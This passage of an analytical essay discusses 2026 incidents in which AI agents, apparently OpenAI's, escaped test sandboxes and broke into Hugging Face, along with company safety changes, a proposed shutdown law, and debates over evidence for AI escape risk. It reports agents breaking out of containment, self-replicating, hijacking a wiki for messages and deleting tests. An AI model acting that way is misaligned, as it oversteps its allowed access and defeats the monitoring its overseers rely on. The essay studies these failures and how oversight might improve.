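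How often this causes harm is less clear. In one survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 47 percent of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports a figure of nearly two thirds from another of the alliance's surveys, which had 418 respondents. The gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on who responds and what they count as an incident. Security companies with products to sell backed at least two of these surveys, so the incident figures may be too high. The answers about access are more useful, because respondents described their own companies' practices and had little reason to make them look worse.

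### Whether incidents make organizations stricter

Optimists can point to industries where people learned to follow tedious rules. Airline crews work through written checklists before every flight. Banks require a second person to approve large payments, and cloud companies try a change on a few machines before releasing it everywhere. These precautions take time every day, but people mostly follow them, partly because they know what happened without them. On this view, AI companies are at an early stage of the same process, and the incidents of 2026 will speed it up.

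OpenAI has changed its rule for serious alarms. If the staff on call cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they should now pause the activity. In June, they continued because they saw no need to stop. The company is also working on tools to halt every test of a given type at once and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the release of its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices.

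The 30-minute rule could still fail if, as in the base-rate example, nearly all the alarms are false, because staff will get used to declaring them false before the half hour is up. In its tests, Anthropic has avoided some of this difficulty with a monitor that blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and then alerts a person. A tired reviewer can't let that action through, but the monitor will also end some harmless tasks, and researchers may press for a less sensitive setting.

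Anthropic also says it is making it harder for reviewers to dismiss a warning. It paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Before the July incidents, it had already moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams had paused most new features. This counts against the view that a company will never put security ahead of its products. But Anthropic concedes that the effort overlooked tests run by outside companies, and its models broke into real systems during such tests.

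Alderson complained in September that he hadn't seen Anthropic or OpenAI promise to run hacking tests only on machines with no internet access at all. Neither has made that promise yet, though both have moved in that direction. Anthropic now blocks access by default, with exceptions for tests that need it. OpenAI bars high-risk work from reaching the internet directly or indirectly, but when a task requires online material, it allows a service that supplies stored copies. These exceptions are reasonable, but OpenAI's package service was also reasonable when the company set it up.

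The comparison with aviation also leaves out the role of outside investigators and regulators. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes independently of the airlines, and a separate regulator can ground aircraft. A reader commenting on the forum version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted OpenAI to allow "NTSB-level access". METR had much less access, and its investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs. Competing airlines must also follow the same rules, while an AI company that pauses voluntarily may lose customers to one that doesn't.

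### What a shutdown law would add

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make part of this compulsory in the United States. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. They would have to keep the means to shut the system down and report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them. A company could appeal against a shutdown order from the Homeland Security secretary, but would have to obey in the meantime. Fines would be as much as $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order. A company that only just qualified would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so even the smaller fine could exceed that income, though it would be a much lighter burden for the largest developers.

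This bill would do little about what went wrong in June. OpenAI could already stop the run and chose not to. The 15-day deadline wouldn't have made a difference either, because OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack the day after discovering it. The bill also doesn't require companies to practise a shutdown, which would have been a good way to find the unlisted version of OpenAI's research model.

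The bill may not apply to such a case, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concludes that the July break-in would fall outside the law. That conclusion is probably too confident. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one, so a court might decide that the exclusion doesn't cover the break-in. The exclusion wasn't a response to the break-in, since *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft is dated July 13, before either company had announced anything.

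A shutdown order would also disrupt customers' work. The bill directs the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and suggests moving essential work to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Without such backups, officials would hesitate to shut down a widely used model for the same reason a company would.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November, though its sponsor wanted it passed before the end of the year. Other proposals would apply at an earlier stage. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let the government stop the release of a model it considers unsafe. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would count losing control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody was harmed. According to *Congress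 moves at tech pace*, a post by a non-lawyer, this would cover any model that breaks out of its test sandbox. If that is right, the bill would have covered OpenAI's problem in May, when agents first got onto the internet.

### Records that would settle it

Companies could publish how many serious alarms went off, how many led to a pause, how long staff took to decide, and how many dismissals later turned out to be wrong. They could also report how many exceptions they had made to their isolation rules and how many of those had ended. Shutdown drills would show how long it takes to stop every copy of a model.

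Real escapes are rare, so a company would also need to stage some without telling the staff on call. Catching 30 out of 30 would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a team that misses one escape in ten on average would still catch all 30 about 4 percent of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04).

Outsiders would have to check the figures, because a company could improve them by changing what it counts as serious. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the worst cases.

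A quiet year that included a major product launch would be a better test than the months after a scandal, when everyone is careful and the figures are least informative. If staff still paused runs as readily at the end of that year as at the start, and exceptions had not accumulated, the pessimists about organizations would have good reason to change their minds.

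## What counts as evidence, and what has changed people's minds

Better records would only persuade people who think today's systems are a good guide to future ones. Someone who expects a much more capable AI to behave differently could accept every figure and stay just as worried. So practitioners and alignment researchers also disagree about whether to rely on demonstrated failures or on arguments about systems that do not exist yet.

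### Engineering and philosophy

In *More Is Different for AI* (January 2022), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt called these two ways of thinking Engineering and Philosophy. In the definitions Field quotes, the engineering approach starts from present and past systems and looks for problems that are already serious, or minor but likely to get worse. The philosophy approach starts from the limit of very advanced systems and takes thought experiments seriously even when they would be implausible for any current system. For example, if a coding agent deletes the tests it should be passing, someone taking the engineering approach will ask how often this happens and how to reduce it, while someone taking the philosophy approach will ask what such an agent would do if it could reach anything it wanted.

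Steinhardt wrote that committed engineers find philosophy confused and ungrounded, while committed philosophers think most engineering work does little for long-term safety. He put the typical machine-learning researcher's sympathy for philosophy at about 0 percent. He started out mostly on the engineering side but came to think philosophy was "significantly underrated by most ML researchers", a line Buteau quotes in *Lessons from Jacob Steinhardt*.

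One reader of another essay in the series, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, asked for evidence that philosophy had predicted anything better, and pointed out that all of Steinhardt's examples of sudden change came from engineering. Steinhardt replied that each approach had its own strengths and limits. He thought the field based its predictions on about 95 percent empiricism and 5 percent philosophy, and he recommended a split closer to 50/50.

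Omohundro predicted in 2008 that a capable system would treat barriers as problems to solve, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents did. Nobody could have predicted that by extrapolating from the software of 2008. But Omohundro gave no date, and he did not predict that agents would attack a company to learn about a check that their test didn't have. He was right about the general kind of failure but said very little about the circumstances, which an engineer needs to know to prevent it.

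In Imbue's interview *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley* (2021), Steinhardt compared the problem to climate change. Regular heat waves and fires eventually made the danger obvious, but people would have wanted to act before then. Subtler measurements gave an earlier warning, and he thought they also helped make the extreme weather convincing. The equivalent for AI might be to count how often models test a sandbox's restrictions, years before one escapes.

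### The demand for a working proof

Computer security has a rule about evidence, "POC or GTFO", which means that anyone who claims an attack is possible should show a proof of concept (a working demonstration) or leave. In *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, the pseudonymous writer lc explains why the field needed this rule. People remember correct predictions of disaster and forget the wrong ones, and nobody notices when a big company doesn't suffer an attack, so pundits do best by listing everything that could go wrong. Warnings also raise security researchers' pay, and the profession attracts people who already think security is a large problem.

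Inexperienced hackers also tend to underestimate defenders. They invent attacks that sound convincing even to a good programmer, but the attacks fail because an engineer on the other side thought of them first. lc calls this "seeing ghosts", a chess term for defending against threats that are not on the board. Under the rule, a hacker gets no credit until the attack works, at least on a toy program.

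lc imagines a 1980s programmer talking to a party guest who thinks the language C makes it too easy to corrupt a computer's memory. When the two only talk, they agree on a defence against an attack that wouldn't normally have worked. When the programmer demands a demonstration, the guest spends eight weeks building one, discovers that the real problem is different and worse, and suggests a better defence. In both versions the internet later goes down anyway, because a cleverer attacker finds a way around the defence. lc still counts the second version as progress, since the people involved now understand the problem. An alignment researcher could answer that such progress is worth much less if nobody gets another try.

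A commenter on lc's essay put this more simply: "I wouldn't even want a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence!" The commenter proposed a gentler rule, that people should either show a working proof or admit they are unsure. They also thought AI safety had already improved over two years by relying more on demonstrations. METR now does much of this work, and its president asked politicians for the same discipline. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he said that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed". At least some people worried about AI have moved towards the practitioners' standards of evidence.

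People who demand a working proof tend to miss new kinds of failure. If a model completes 1,000 test runs without an escape, a tester can be fairly confident that the chance of an escape is below about 0.3 percent per run, because a model with that chance would get through 1,000 runs only about 5 percent of the time (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). This is good evidence about that model in those tests, but the figure doesn't apply to the next model, which is a different system.

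Arguments that future AI systems will escape human control are hard to test because almost any observation can fit them. If a model attacks its sandbox, the theory looks right. If it behaves well, a believer can reply that it is too weak to try, or that it has detected that it is being tested. Either reply may be true, but a theory that fits every possible result gains no support from any of them. People can avoid this problem by saying in advance which results would change their minds, and by how much.

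### Two attempts at persuasion

Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings: an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay by the technologist Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about preventing malicious use of AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinion shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to rule out chance.

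Field takes this as a sign of settled worldviews, but it may only show that reading for less than five minutes has very little effect. Of the 111 respondents, 87 got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a fairly large effect. The written comments are more revealing, because they show readers rejecting the kind of evidence as much as the conclusion. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to drawing conclusions from the trend in a graph.

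In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. For eight weeks they read, argued online and held moderated calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

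The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change their estimates. They and the organizers considered about 250 ideas. The table gives each group's median estimate of the risk if certain events happened.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate at the start | 0.1% | 25% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% |
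| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 0.1% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.1% | 2% |

Answering the METR question would do the most to bring the groups' views closer together. The median sceptic gave it a 1 percent chance of coming true, and the median concerned participant gave it 25 percent. If it came true, the sceptics' median estimate of AI risk would rise tenfold, but the concerned group's would stay the same because they already considered the finding plausible. If it had not come true by 2030, the concerned group's median estimate of AI risk would fall to about 23 percent.

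For one typical pair, who started 22.7 points apart, a positive finding would widen the gap to 30.3 points and a negative one would narrow it to 19.2. Combining their forecasts gives a 22 percent chance of a positive finding, so they could expect to end up

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points apart.

The best crux therefore closes only about one point of the gap, or roughly 5 percent of it. Evidence could in principle refute the concerned group's view, but seven years of good news on this question would barely change it.

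The two groups agreed on more than these figures suggest. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a severe bad outcome from AI at 30 percent and the concerned group at 40 percent. The sceptics mainly expected events to move slowly and guardrails to hold for longer. One of them argued that experts understate "the merit of very good but not perfect guardrails", a point many engineers would also make.

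In an earlier and larger tournament, four months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters also moved neither side much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two sides about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their forecasting records don't show which side to trust either. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says that questions resolving in 2030 should show whether the people who forecast best several years ahead also hold different views about long-term risk.

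### Whether the best crux has resolved

The METR question is still open, but the evidence for yes is much stronger than it was. *RepliBench*, a 2025 test suite, broke self-replication into 86 tasks and concluded that the five leading models tested posed no credible threat, though they succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving rapidly.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concludes that those agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Each company could have left the study without anyone outside knowing, so the report is weaker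 evidence than a compulsory inspection would be.

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an American group, demonstrated models breaking into computers, copying themselves and using the copies to attack more machines. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that self-replication is "no longer hypothetical".

The self-replication experiment supplied the proof of concept that the "POC or GTFO" rule requires, but it didn't settle the argument. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using such agents than about AI getting out of control. A security expert in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* pointed out that malware "has been moving copies of itself around for decades". Because the models were following instructions, the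 experiment showed that they could copy themselves but not whether they would do so unasked.

The July break-in came closer to showing that, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. However, they weren't trying to survive, and OpenAI did stop them. The crux requires all three abilities outside the laboratory, and evading shutdown has the least evidence. But with four years left, the sceptics' 1 percent estimate already looks much too low. Even a yes might not persuade every sceptic. One warned in 2023 that the abilities might exist only in a very weak form, and that finding them would lead people to build better guardrails.

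### People whose views can be dated

Bruce Schneier seems at first to have changed his mind dramatically. In mid-2023 he signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but he regretted it within days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explained that he did not think AI threatened human extinction. He quoted approvingly from his 2018 book, in which he expected people to see new security risks coming "long before they get here". By August 2026 he was calling attempts to control AI futile.

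The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because his Foreign Policy essay is mainly about restrictions on access and development and does not deny that a well-built sandbox could hold one system. He thinks those restrictions will fail while capable models are free to download. He recommends giving defenders the best AI available, and points out that Hugging Face had to analyse the attack with a Chinese model because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were blocked for such work.

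The break-in did not clearly refute his older prediction either. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and June but did not act in time.

In *When AI goes rogue*, an August 2026 interview in the Harvard Gazette, Harvard computer scientist James Mickens says his group published a paper in 2025 on making sandboxes harder to escape, and some people told him he was guarding against "a sci-fi eventuality". A year later, such escapes had happened. This is a fairly clear case where people's demand for a demonstration delayed useful work, although Mickens doesn't say how many people were dismissive or whether they have changed their minds.

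Mickens also says that "a healthy minority" of security researchers are skeptical of the companies' disclosures. The cynics among them suspect that sandboxes had failed before, and that the companies announced these failures to prepare for claiming they had built AGI. Readers of Schneier's blog made similar accusations, and one wrote that a secure sandbox wouldn't have let anything out.

Part of this suspicion has held up. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, reports that in an earlier incident OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki as a message board, and that the company apparently knew for months before the public did. But a company hoping to turn misbehaviour into publicity had little reason to keep that incident quiet. The publicity motive also can't explain why the British government's AISI, which had no model to sell, reported on its own faulty tests.

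Clear examples of alignment researchers who have become much less worried are hard to find. The closest documented case is the concerned group of 2023, in which six of the 11 members lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six credited the response of politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of catastrophe, and one gave no reason. The group's members were anonymous, and not all were alignment researchers. The shortage of named cases is only weak evidence that such people are rare, since a researcher who stops worrying may leave the field and write about something else.

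### Why the groups differ

Practitioners usually explain the disagreement by pointing to their experience, which accounts for some of it. People who have repaired many systems expect to repair the next one. But Mickens and the cynics he describes work in the same profession and read the same incident reports differently. Most of the 2023 sceptics were forecasters, yet they shared the engineers' trust in guardrails and slow change. Both groups may be used to being scored on results, which teaches people to distrust arguments with many untested steps.

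Field prefers the explanation that sceptics don't know the literature. The 2023 project is strong evidence against this as a general explanation. Its sceptics read the main arguments for concern and could summarize them in terms the other side would accept, but still hardly changed their views. Unfamiliarity may explain more among working engineers, who have less reason to read these arguments, but nobody has tested this by having a group of them spend 80 hours on the material.

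If security specialists gain from alarm, as lc says, more of them should be alarmed about AI than are. Perhaps the incentive works differently here, because calling the break-ins ordinary security failures makes them a job for security engineers. lc doubts that money explains the alignment researchers' views, having found them "extraordinarily sincere". But sincere researchers can still be self-selected. People who find the arguments for AI risk convincing are more likely to take a job studying it, which could produce much of the divide even if the work itself changed nobody's opinion. A survey that questioned students before they chose a career, and again five years later, could separate self-selection from the effect of the work.

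The 2023 results add trust in colleagues as an explanation, one that neither side tends to give for its own views. For each group, the most informative event that could happen before 2030 was a change of mind among people like themselves. The concerned group's median would fall from 25 to 6 percent if leading alignment researchers became much less worried, while the sceptics' median would not move. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably not mere deference, since a respected colleague's change of mind suggests that there is new information. Even so, engineers may find a warning from an engineer such as Mickens more persuasive than the same warning from an alignment researcher.
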